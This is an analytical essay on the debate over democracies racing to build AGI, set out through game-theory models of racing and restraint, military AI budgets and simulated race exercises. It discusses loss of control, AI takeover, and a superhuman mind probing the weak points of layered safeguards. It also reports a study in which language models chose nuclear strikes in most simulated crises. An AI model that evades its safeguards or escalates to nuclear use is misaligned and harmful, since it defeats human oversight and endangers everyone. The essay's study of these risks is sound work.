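# Critics of the Democratic "AGI Entente" and the Argument That Racing Is Self-Defeating

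## The plan for democracies to reach AGI first, and three critics of it

The entente strategy is a plan for a coalition of democracies to build very powerful AI before authoritarian states do, and to use the lead to protect themselves and spread democracy. Its best-known statement is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Within three months, Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), and Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), responded that such a race endangers whoever wins it. Paul Scharre had already made a narrower argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), that belief in a military AI arms race can itself lead states to field unsafe systems.

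Both sides use several terms that need defining. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all of them. Amodei finds "AGI" imprecise and too tied to science fiction, so he writes "powerful AI" instead. Loss of control means that people can no longer meaningfully constrain what an AI system does, even if it starts acting in ways nobody intended. A decisive military advantage is a lead large enough to overpower every rival, including its nuclear deterrent. A country with far better drones and codebreakers than its enemies would not have a decisive advantage as long as it still had to fear nuclear retaliation.

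### The entente strategy

Most of Amodei's essay is about how AI could improve health and reduce poverty. The strategy takes up a few paragraphs near the end, and he calls it his "current guess". The coalition would secure its AI supply chain, scale up its systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. During the resulting lead, which might be temporary, it would use AI to gain clear military superiority (the stick) and share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy (the carrot). Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology abroad. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the contest and taking the benefits. He calls the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the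 year the Soviet Union fell.

A footnote in the essay credits the name to a forthcoming paper by RAND, the American policy research institute, and Tegmark also attributes the word to RAND. But *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper, expressly declines to offer a plan for winning the race. It recommends that the United States focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes.

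Critics usually give the motive for the plan less attention than it deserves. Amodei expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to think it will favor democracy. If anything, he suspects it will favor autocracy, because autocrats depend on propaganda and surveillance and AI should make both much better. He points out that American policymakers once expected trade to liberalize China, and it didn't. An authoritarian state that got powerful AI first could overpower the democracies or, even if it left them alone, abuse its own citizens with tools no earlier dictator had. He thinks repressive governments survive partly by keeping people from finding out how many others share their discontent. A government with superhuman surveillance might keep that up indefinitely. Amodei calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate", and for anyone who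 thinks it likely, staying out of the race is no longer the cautious choice. A reader replying to Tegmark's essay identified the central question, which is whether loss of control is a greater danger than more or less permanent authoritarian rule.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a stronger version of the case in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world is at stake. According to an online *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects AGI to speed up AI research and so produce vastly superhuman systems about a year later. A lead of some months could then decide the outcome. If China got there first, it might establish a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. Aschenbrenner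 thought aligning such systems (getting them to pursue the goals people intend) would be difficult but probably doable, and he worried more about theft. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, highlighted his warning that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, and his prediction that superintelligence would become the United States' most important national defense project.

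Part of this soon reached Congress through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises it. The commission published 32 recommendations on November 19, 2024, and MeriTalk reported that the top one was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman noted that the recommendation had not yet changed much. The prevailing view in Washington was still that the United States should keep a general technological lead over China, which does not require racing to ASI.

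### Three critics

Tegmark is a physicist at MIT whose research group has worked on AI safety since 2017. His objection rests on a forecast that people will build AGI before they know how to control it, whenever that happens. He argues that most work called alignment trains language models not to say harmful things, but leaves open what goals they would pursue if they could. Researchers still struggle even to define what a language model's goals are. He also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid that connects language models to memory, databases and other software, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids barely a field. If he is right, both sides lose once either one builds AGI, so he calls the contest a "suicide race". He would have the United States develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps us reach specific goals, at full speed, and hold back AGI until somebody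 can show that it is controllable.

The strength of this argument depends on the forecast, which is one informed person's reading of the field. Aschenbrenner looked at much the same research in the same year and reached the opposite conclusion. Tegmark says that he and the entente's supporters agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over. They disagree about whether the coalition would let that happen.

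Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of the University of Oxford, take no position on how likely loss of control is. Instead, they grant two assumptions they find in the case for racing and ask what follows. The first is that ASI gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. If so, a rival that sees an American ASI project nearing completion has good reason to sabotage or attack it. A system that can defeat every army on earth would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower everyone else in the United States, which would undermine the democracy the race is meant to defend. Most of this argument does not depend on Tegmark's pessimism about alignment.

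This argument only works against people who hold the assumptions it starts from. Aschenbrenner plainly does, since he compares the advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons and expects those who have superintelligence to dominate those who don't. The argument is harder to apply to Amodei. Katzke and Futerman attribute to him a claim about ASI, but the passage they quote is only about AI, and he never writes that it would cancel a nuclear deterrent. He also expects AI that builds better AI to have a smaller effect than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. By Katzke and Futerman's own reasoning, military gains that arrive gradually would let other states keep up, so nobody would get a decisive advantage. Amodei could reply that the chip controls are meant to stop rivals from keeping up, but a rival that is slowly falling behind has plenty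 of time to notice and interfere.

Scharre served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, worked at the Pentagon, and is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His 2021 article is about the AI that armed forces were then adopting, not AGI. He warns that competition could push militaries to field systems they haven't properly tested, and could speed up warfare until people lose control of it. He argues that countries compete in space and cyberspace despite the dangers, and that the sensible response to military AI is to shape the competition so that all sides keep the risks in mind, not for the United States to stop. One could accept everything in the article and still support much of what Amodei proposes. In remarks to TIME, Scharre moved somewhat closer to the other critics, saying that there might be AI systems "we simply shouldn't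 build", though he added that we don't yet know.

### Why Scharre said there was no arms race

When Scharre wrote, both critics and promoters of military AI talked of an "AI arms race". He objected to the phrase, and first to the word "arms", because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. Countries may well be racing to adopt it, as they once raced to industrialize, and the stakes can be enormous. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia, which industrialized late, increased its output per person by only 7%. Those gains came from whole economies, and Scharre likewise expects the larger long-run advantages of AI to come from civilian uses.

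Scharre used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at once. The growth must come from the rivalry itself and not from domestic causes, and the states must have roughly comparable power and foreign policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10%, and sometimes reaches 20 or 25%. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about power and rivalry, but he thought they did not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion.

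If AI made up 0.7% of the budget, doubling AI spending in a single year would have raised total spending by 0.7%, too little to move a military from Wallace's normal range of growth into his abnormal one. Scharre admitted that the estimate was crude, because nobody can count AI systems the way they count battleships, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of seven or more to change the conclusion. A different definition of an arms race would be a bigger problem for his argument. Some scholars set other thresholds and some set none, though most look for a rapid rise in spending or forces.

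Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma rather than an arms race. He took the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. Charles Glaser pointed out that this is not always bad, since fear may deter a rival. The harm comes when the rival responds in kind, which may leave both states poorer and no safer, or even less safe. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and the result was more suffering on both sides with no great military advantage for either. None of this required a surge in military budgets, which is why the concept suits AI better than "arms race" does. Glaser also held that competing is sometimes the rational choice even when the other side will respond, and that sometimes restraint or arms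 control is. Scharre can therefore worry about the competition without asking his own country to leave it.

He also had a practical reason. If officials keep announcing an AI arms race, other states may rush to deploy their own systems and skimp on testing.

### Whether the claim still holds

In October 2025 Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI still made up only about 1% of the US defense budget. He called the contest with China an "adoption competition" over which military can put the technology to use.

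Six months later the Pentagon asked for far more. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $46.0 billion for AI computing infrastructure, $2.4 billion for a largely classified line called AI-enabled deterrence, and $0.5 billion for showcase AI projects. Together these make up $48.9 billion, or about 3.4% of a $1,450 billion total. A further $53.6 billion for drones and defenses against them brings the share to 7%. Both shares are well above the 2020 figure of about 1%, but the comparison is loose because the old figure covered research and development, whereas most of the new AI money is for computing infrastructure and much of the drone money would go to areas such as logistics and interceptors.

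The whole defense request also grew by $445 billion, or 44%, in a single year, according to MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*. That is far beyond Wallace's threshold, even after inflation. The request would exceed the threshold even without the $102.5 billion for AI and drones, since it would still grow by about a third. The department requested more for the defense industrial base, $113.1 billion, and another $47.0 billion for munitions. Officials justified the industrial money partly as a revival of American manufacturing, the sort of domestic cause Wallace excluded. His test also requires a matching surge in a rival state, which can't be established from an American budget.

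The money may not arrive, because all $102.5 billion is in a $350 billion package that depends on a special budget bill outside the annual process. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, reported in July that top Republican appropriators had voiced doubts about such a bill. (Lackey's employer sells AI planning software to the military, and he was arguing for more spending on it.) Most of the request from the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group depends on this bill. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and asked for $54.6 billion, of which only $1 billion was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into its regular defense bill for fiscal 2027. Its summary, *Defense,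 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group.

Scharre's claim therefore still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than it was in 2021. AI is now a visible part of the Pentagon's budget request, and if Congress granted the full request, American military spending would be growing at an arms-race pace, though mostly for reasons other than AI. His argument about the security dilemma doesn't depend on these figures. He also hasn't turned against competing. Scharre (2026) wrote in March that the Pentagon needs to adopt AI faster, and that slow bureaucracies, acquisition rules and military culture are holding it back, not worries about ethics. He added that the processes for making sure the systems work "will need to catch up".

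## When a race leaves both sides worse off

Tegmark, like Katzke and Futerman, asks for more than Scharre does, because he wants states to hold back from building the most powerful AI. A state that holds back while its rival builds could lose badly, and Aschenbrenner thought this made restraint close to hopeless. He wrote that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because the incentive to race ahead, and the fear that others would do so, would be too great. A state that is only afraid will hold back once it has enough reason to trust its rival, but a state with an incentive to race will do so even if it is certain that its rival has stopped. Which of these describes the United States and China depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes.

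### Three rankings

In a prisoner's dilemma between two states that can each race or hold back, each would most like to race alone. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back alone. The philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen, in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), uses building nuclear weapons as an example. Suppose a bomb costs 1 to build, and a state that gets it first can take 2 from its rival. A state that builds alone gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, the result is a standoff and each loses 1. Building is better whatever the other side does, so both build, although both would have preferred that neither did. Trust doesn't help, because a state that was sure its rival would hold back would still gain by building.

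In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, the first two outcomes trade places, so each state likes mutual restraint best. But a state still does better to race if its rival does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing course alone. Mutual restraint can last without enforcement as long as each state believes the other will keep to it.

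Tegmark's suicide race in *The Hopium Wars* is more extreme, because both sides lose if either one finishes. If every outcome except mutual restraint is equally terrible, a state can't gain by building, and once its rival has built, its own choice makes no difference. It should hold back even if it doesn't trust its rival at all. Yet Tegmark predicts that if the West races, China almost certainly will too. China would have good reason to follow in a trust dilemma, but with Tegmark's payoffs it would gain nothing by doing so, so his prediction makes sense only if China's leaders see the payoffs differently.

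| Game | Outcomes from best to worst | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone, both hold back, both race, hold back alone | Race | Race |
| Trust dilemma | Both hold back, race alone, both race, hold back alone | Hold back | Race |
| Suicide race | Both hold back, then all the others equally | Hold back | Makes no difference |

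### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to ASI is a trust dilemma, because the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power make racing worse for a state than mutual restraint, even if its rival holds back. They illustrate this with a table in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

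The printed table shows a trust dilemma only if the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player whose choices label the columns. The surrounding text makes clear that this reading is intended, but by the usual convention the first number belongs to the row player. Under that convention, a state that holds back alone would get 2 and a state that races alone would get 0, so holding back would always be better and there would be no dilemma.

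Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 10p to it on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. Katzke and Futerman don't do this calculation, but they conclude that verification "could be far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible.

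That conclusion is sensitive to the payoffs, which are only illustrative. The confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint depends on how much it loses by racing alone when it could have shared in restraint (here 10 − 2), compared with how much it loses by holding back alone when it could have joined the race (here 1 − 0). Katzke and Futerman write that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, which isn't quite right. If the payoff for racing alone were 9.5 instead of 2, that gap would stay the same, but a state would need 67% confidence instead of 11%.

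Their worked example is much less encouraging than their table. In it, the United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, but also a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If China built it, the result would be either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which a state concerned above all with its survival counts as equally bad. A 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too.

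This is still a trust dilemma, since the United States would hold back if it were fully confident that its rival would too. Katzke and Futerman use the example to explain why a state might build ASI despite the danger to humanity, and they are right that cooperation doesn't require states to put humanity first. But a treaty that has to provide 90% confidence is much harder to achieve than one that has to provide 11%.

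### When the game changes type

Papenhausen's model bases the payoffs on three estimates about AI: W, the gain from winning the race with the AI under control; D, the loss if control fails; and q, the chance that it fails. If neither side builds ASI, both get 0. If both build it, each has an equal chance of finishing first, and the first ASI settles the outcome for everyone.

Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD. Mutual restraint is worth zero, so building alone is worse when q > W/(W + D). The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a trust dilemma above it. Papenhausen was responding to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that restraint can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good. If losing control is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad,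 to 1%.

The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose the race, so a state's dread of coming second, however strong, can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) makes the related point, about the phrase "arms race", that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly". Papenhausen credits the idea to Grace's earlier posts.

Papenhausen considers it conservative to assume that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. By their own estimates, then, an agreement with China should be possible, at least in game-theoretic terms. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) cites a lower estimate from a survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. At 5%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma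 unless losing control is more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. Nobody knows the right ratio. One reader of Papenhausen's post suggested that winning might be as good as doom is bad, because the winner could use the universe's resources for its own ends, but doubted that real decision-makers think this way.

Even above the threshold, restraint may be hard to achieve. Papenhausen doesn't calculate how confident a state would need to be that its rival will hold back, but the answer follows from the same assumptions. Let winning be worth 1, losing the race −1, and loss of control −9. If the rival holds back, building is worse than holding back by 10q − 1. If the rival builds, holding back is worse than building by 1 − q. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better on average when p(10q − 1) > (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p > (1 − q)/(9q). The middle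 column below uses this formula, and the last column repeats the calculation for a state that considers losing the race as bad as loss of control.

| Chance that control fails | Confidence needed if losing the race costs 1 | Confidence needed if losing the race costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |
| 90% | 1% | 6% |

If the chance of losing control is exactly 10%, a state would have to be certain that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. Restraint is therefore practically hopeless at the low end of "10% or more" and fairly easy at the high end, which makes Papenhausen's conclusion about Amodei and Musk weaker than it looks. The required confidence falls to the 11% implied by Katzke and Futerman's table when the chance of losing control reaches 50%, although their payoffs also reflect the dangers of war and of lost democracy. The calculation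 also assumes that loss of control is no more likely when both sides race than when one builds alone. If racing makes it more likely, joining a race becomes less attractive and restraint requires less confidence in the rival.

### When AGI is coming anyway

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that either game is possible, although the title names only the prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline speed and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than 0.5. If either one accelerates, both countries also lose c, which represents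 catastrophic risks.

Accelerating alone therefore brings a country an average gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the payoffs of a trust dilemma.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.25, so the gain from accelerating alone is 20. Two countries at baseline speed can expect 60 each. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone can expect 70, so it will accelerate. If c is 30, it can expect only 50 and would rather stay at baseline, provided its rival does too. It would need to be about 67% confident that its rival will stay at baseline (the gain of 20 divided by c).

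But Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI and that the two countries can choose only how fast they go, so mutual restraint still ends in AGI, though of a less risky kind. The model can therefore help answer whether two countries might both slow down, but not whether they might agree, as Tegmark wants, not to build AGI until somebody knows how to control it. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries view the risks and benefits the same way. If one of them thought being first was worth the risk, it would accelerate, and the other would then do better to accelerate too, however worried it was.

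They also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round and AGI may arrive in any of them. Even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, the countries can keep holding back if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. Each can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, but this works only if it can detect the other's acceleration. Because the chance of AGI is the same in every round, this version can't show what happens when both sides see AGI getting closer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic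 growth.

Tan, a finance researcher, looks at a race that is already under way. The first country to deploy AGI pays an investment cost I and wins a prize V if the AGI turns out to be aligned, which has probability π. The other country gets nothing. If the AGI is misaligned, both suffer the same damage D. The expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I for leading and −(1 − π)D for following. The damage term is the same in both, so leading is better whenever V > I/π. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where countries deploy even though they expect a net loss.

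If investment costs 1, the odds of alignment are even and the damage is 10, a country would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds 2, but it expects to come out ahead only if the prize exceeds 12. Raising the damage to 100 raises the second threshold to 102 and leaves the first at 2. A larger potential catastrophe therefore doesn't slow the race, but it widens the range of prizes for which a country would race at an expected loss.

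This result is useful, but it doesn't refute the trust dilemma. Shared damage also cancels out in the other two models once the rival is sure to go ahead, which is why racing is the best response in both. If the prize is 6 and the damage 10, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower 5, whereas both would lose nothing if neither deployed. A country sure that its rival would wait would therefore wait too. In the May 2026 revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before the race begins, while his own model treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. To close the suicide region, he proposes making the leader privately liable for the damage, to discourage unsafe deployment, and promising the follower a share of the prize, to weaken the reason to deploy first.

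Tan's more worrying addition concerns countries or companies that each believe their own AGI is likelier to be aligned than their rival's. In that case the damage, D, no longer cancels out, and a larger D gives each side a reason to deploy sooner. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium". If the damage is 100 and the chances of alignment differ by ten percentage points, the premium is 10. He attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei.

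Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of D. Papenhausen's model gives more reason for hope. A state whose estimate of the risk rose from 11% to 20% after an accident would need about half as much confidence in its rival as before. That could make an agreement work if the two sides weren't yet committed to racing.

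### Whose payoffs count

All these models treat a state as a single player with a single set of payoffs, but the people who decide whether to race may stand to gain much more from winning than their citizens do. Katzke and Futerman count it as a cost of winning that a few people would hold so much power at home, but someone who expects to be one of those few could see it as a benefit. Readers of Papenhausen's post added that a leader might hope ASI would cure aging in time to save their own life. Papenhausen thought government leaders mostly don't consider this, but the heads of AI companies might.

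Personal gains of this kind raise W, and with it the threshold. If a leader thought winning was as good as losing control was bad, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma for them at any risk below 50%, even if for the public it was a trust dilemma above 10%. But leaders would also lose everything if control failed, and they can't be sure of ending up in charge. Katzke and Futerman point out that control might fall to a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment. A president or party chief who took that possibility seriously would have a selfish reason to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise argues that supporters of racing overestimate its private benefits. The objection about personal gains is strongest when the people running an AI project also decide whether it goes ahead.

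Someone who fears permanent authoritarian rule more than loss of control will also assign different payoffs. The reader who raised this with Tegmark said Amodei put the chance of doom at 5 to 25%, but guessed that he would put the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody intervened. One way to include this fear is to lower the payoff for losing the race. The last column of the table shows that this leaves the type of game unchanged but can greatly raise the confidence a state needs, from 44% to 80% when the risk of losing control is 20%.

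The other way weakens the case for restraint more. Papenhausen assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds. Amodei suspects that AI favors autocracy, so he might not accept that. If mutual restraint still left a 50% chance of a dictatorship as bad as loss of control, and building first would prevent it, then with W at 1 and D at 9, restraint would carry an expected loss of 4.5. The threshold would rise from 10% to 55%. Anyone who believed this and put the risk of losing control at 25% or less would do better to race even if they were certain the rival would hold back. Below 10%, they would even prefer a race between both sides to mutual restraint. However, the reader's guess can't simply be used here, because it was about a world in which nobody intervenes, and an agreement between the United States and China to hold back would be a very large intervention.

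Tegmark replied that even someone who thinks authoritarian rule is much more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it, and that China would be just as crazy to do so. He expects both sides to keep building more powerful tool AI instead. Presumably, mutually assured destruction would still leave neither with an incentive to try to conquer the other. Another reader added that authoritarian rule can last only if people keep control of the AI. People who agree that a controlled AGI would probably lead to dictatorship could therefore still disagree about whether dictatorship or extinction is the greater danger, depending on whether they think anyone would stay in control.

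The reply works well if Tegmark's forecast is right. If the chance of losing control is 90%, treating defeat as equal to doom raises the confidence a state needs only from 1% to 6%. If the chance is 20%, the fear of dictatorship still matters a great deal, and Tegmark's answer then depends on tool AI being safe for democracy. Controllable AI could include the surveillance systems Amodei worries about. Nuclear deterrence might stop a government with such tools from conquering its neighbors, but it would not protect the people living under that government. An entente victory might not help them either, unless the coalition was prepared to use its lead to change how they were governed.

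## How racing itself creates the danger

Papenhausen's model uses the same chance of losing control whether one state builds ASI alone or two race to build it. Critics of racing think the race itself makes disaster more likely, partly because people in a hurry skip safety work and because a state that expects to lose may attack.

### Skipped tests and faster wars

Scharre's case starts with ordinary weapons programs. His main example in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four Ospreys crashed during development, killing 30 servicemembers. One hazard was vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. The program planned 103 tests for this hazard but, under schedule pressure, did only 33. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 people. The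 program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing possible.

The Osprey shows the harm haste can do, but the pressure came from a budget deadline rather than a foreign rival, so Scharre has to infer that rivalry would have the same effect. He expects AI to make the problem worse, because machine learning can fail in new ways and the Pentagon hadn't worked out how to test for them. He cites a 2019 RAND assessment that found the Pentagon's testing methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety" of AI applications.

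Scharre accepts that no military wants weapons it can't rely on, but armed forces still tolerate many accidents. He notes that military equipment is often tougher than the commercial equivalent, yet accidents caused nearly 32% of American servicemembers' deaths between 2006 and 2020. Slow bureaucracies don't guarantee careful testing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

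Scharre's second worry is the speed of war. Machines react faster than people, so a state whose enemy automates its forces may feel it has to do the same, even if the machines make worse decisions. Each step might be sensible, but leaders could end up commanding forces that fight faster than they can follow, and then struggle to limit or end a war. Scharre compares this to financial markets, where high-speed automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes", sudden, dramatic swings in prices. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when a price moves too fast. Nobody can impose a circuit breaker on warring states, so they would have to agree on one themselves.

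Commanders want to control their own forces, and Scharre thinks people and machines make the best decisions together. When he wrote, the speed of combat required automation only in a few areas, such as defending ships and bases against incoming missiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but argues that the fear of AI launching such weapons distracts from more realistic threats. Scharre worries that competition will push states to let machines make military decisions, while the study examines what models do once they are allowed to decide.

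### Building AGI before anyone can control it

Tegmark expects AGI to arrive before reliable ways to control it, and a race would leave less time to develop them. In *The Hopium Wars* he asks that AGI meet numerical safety standards, as other dangerous technologies must. By his figures, a jet engine's risk of failure has to be below 0.0001% per hour, and a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown below 0.0001% per year. He would bar companies from developing or deploying AGI until they could offer quantitative safety guarantees.

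Tegmark also challenged readers to produce an actual plan for controlling AGI, and several responded. One suggested training a system on large artificial datasets that illustrate human values, before or while it becomes very capable, instead of correcting its behavior afterwards. Another described agents built from language models that would have to check the likely results of any major action against a written set of ethical principles. Tegmark replied to the first that the plan contained no proofs or even numerical limits on the risk. He thought it would be crazy to launch AGI on that basis, especially since a superhuman mind might look for weaknesses in its safeguards.

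The reader answered that proofs are out of reach and unnecessary. Proving a system harmless would require ruling out every harmful thing it might do in the world, and nobody knows how to list them all. The reader preferred "swiss-cheese style" safety, in which several imperfect safeguards each catch some failures the others miss. The reader was also open to requiring developers to estimate that their AI had less than a 1% chance of ending the world. A 1% limit is 10,000 times the yearly meltdown risk Tegmark cited for a reactor.

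Layered safeguards work well if they fail independently. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions, together they miss only 0.1%. But if a system can find the actions that all three miss, the second and third layers add very little. Tegmark's point about a mind that searches for weaknesses is therefore a serious objection to layered safeguards, though it matters less for systems that aren't trying to get around them. The reader who proposed the ethical checks conceded that having a plan is only the start of showing that a system is safe. Such a plan still needs testing, and a race leaves less time for that.

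By late 2026, AI systems were far more capable than the ones Tegmark had written about, but the methods for aligning and monitoring them were still imperfect. This fits his forecast, and it means nobody should treat the control problem as solved. It doesn't refute the case for layered safeguards, which never depended on any one method being perfect.

Katzke and Futerman raise a similar worry without predicting how hard AI will be to control. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very suddenly, perhaps because AI systems have taken over AI research, since gradual progress would let rivals keep up or interfere. But sudden improvement is also the hardest kind to control, because methods that work on one system may fail on a far more powerful one and researchers would have little time to find new ones. Anyone who races because they expect a decisive advantage should therefore also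 expect very little time to make the system safe.

Supporters of racing can reply that safety researchers need advanced AI to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. *Against racing to AGI* has a good answer. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI gets replaced twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to study or use it before they face something more powerful. The loss could disappear if racing also doubled the resources for safety work, but competitors have more reason to spend the extra money on getting ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of testing systems for danger, which is of little use if competitive pressure keeps a developer from stopping when it finds some.

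Warnings about AGI might encourage racing. One of Tegmark's readers pointed out that a government that believes it can contain AGI in a laboratory may want to build it first to learn how dangerous a rival's version would be. More alarming warnings would lead that government to spend more, unless they also convinced it that the AI would escape from the laboratory.

### Why a rival might attack first

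Even perfect control of ASI wouldn't prevent a war over who gets it. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers a first strike can still hit back. An ASI that could find and disable a rival's missiles and submarines would take that ability away. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival that expected this would have reason to attack American data centers and chip factories before the system was finished. The rival would risk retaliation, but it might bet that a cyberattack, a conventional strike or even a small nuclear one would lead only to a limited war. A state that puts its survival first might prefer that risk to being permanently at another country's mercy.

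They consider three reasons such an attack might not happen. Rivals might not understand what ASI could do, but then they wouldn't be racing to build it, and the United States wouldn't need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but rivals would probably detect a project that large from its energy use, supply chains and researchers' activities. Or rivals might hold off because they thought they could win the race, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

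Espionage creates a further dilemma. If China can steal the research, or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), the American lead shrinks. If it can't, it has more reason to attack. Strict security might also mean concentrating the project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy. A rival that can copy the technology has less need to bomb it, so poor security might make the race pointless without making war especially likely.

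### What happened in simulated races

Katzke and Futerman support their argument with evidence from a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some of their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

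In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from getting the most advanced AI, and in a few, somebody used nuclear weapons. No team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. The three facilitators ended up much more worried about war.

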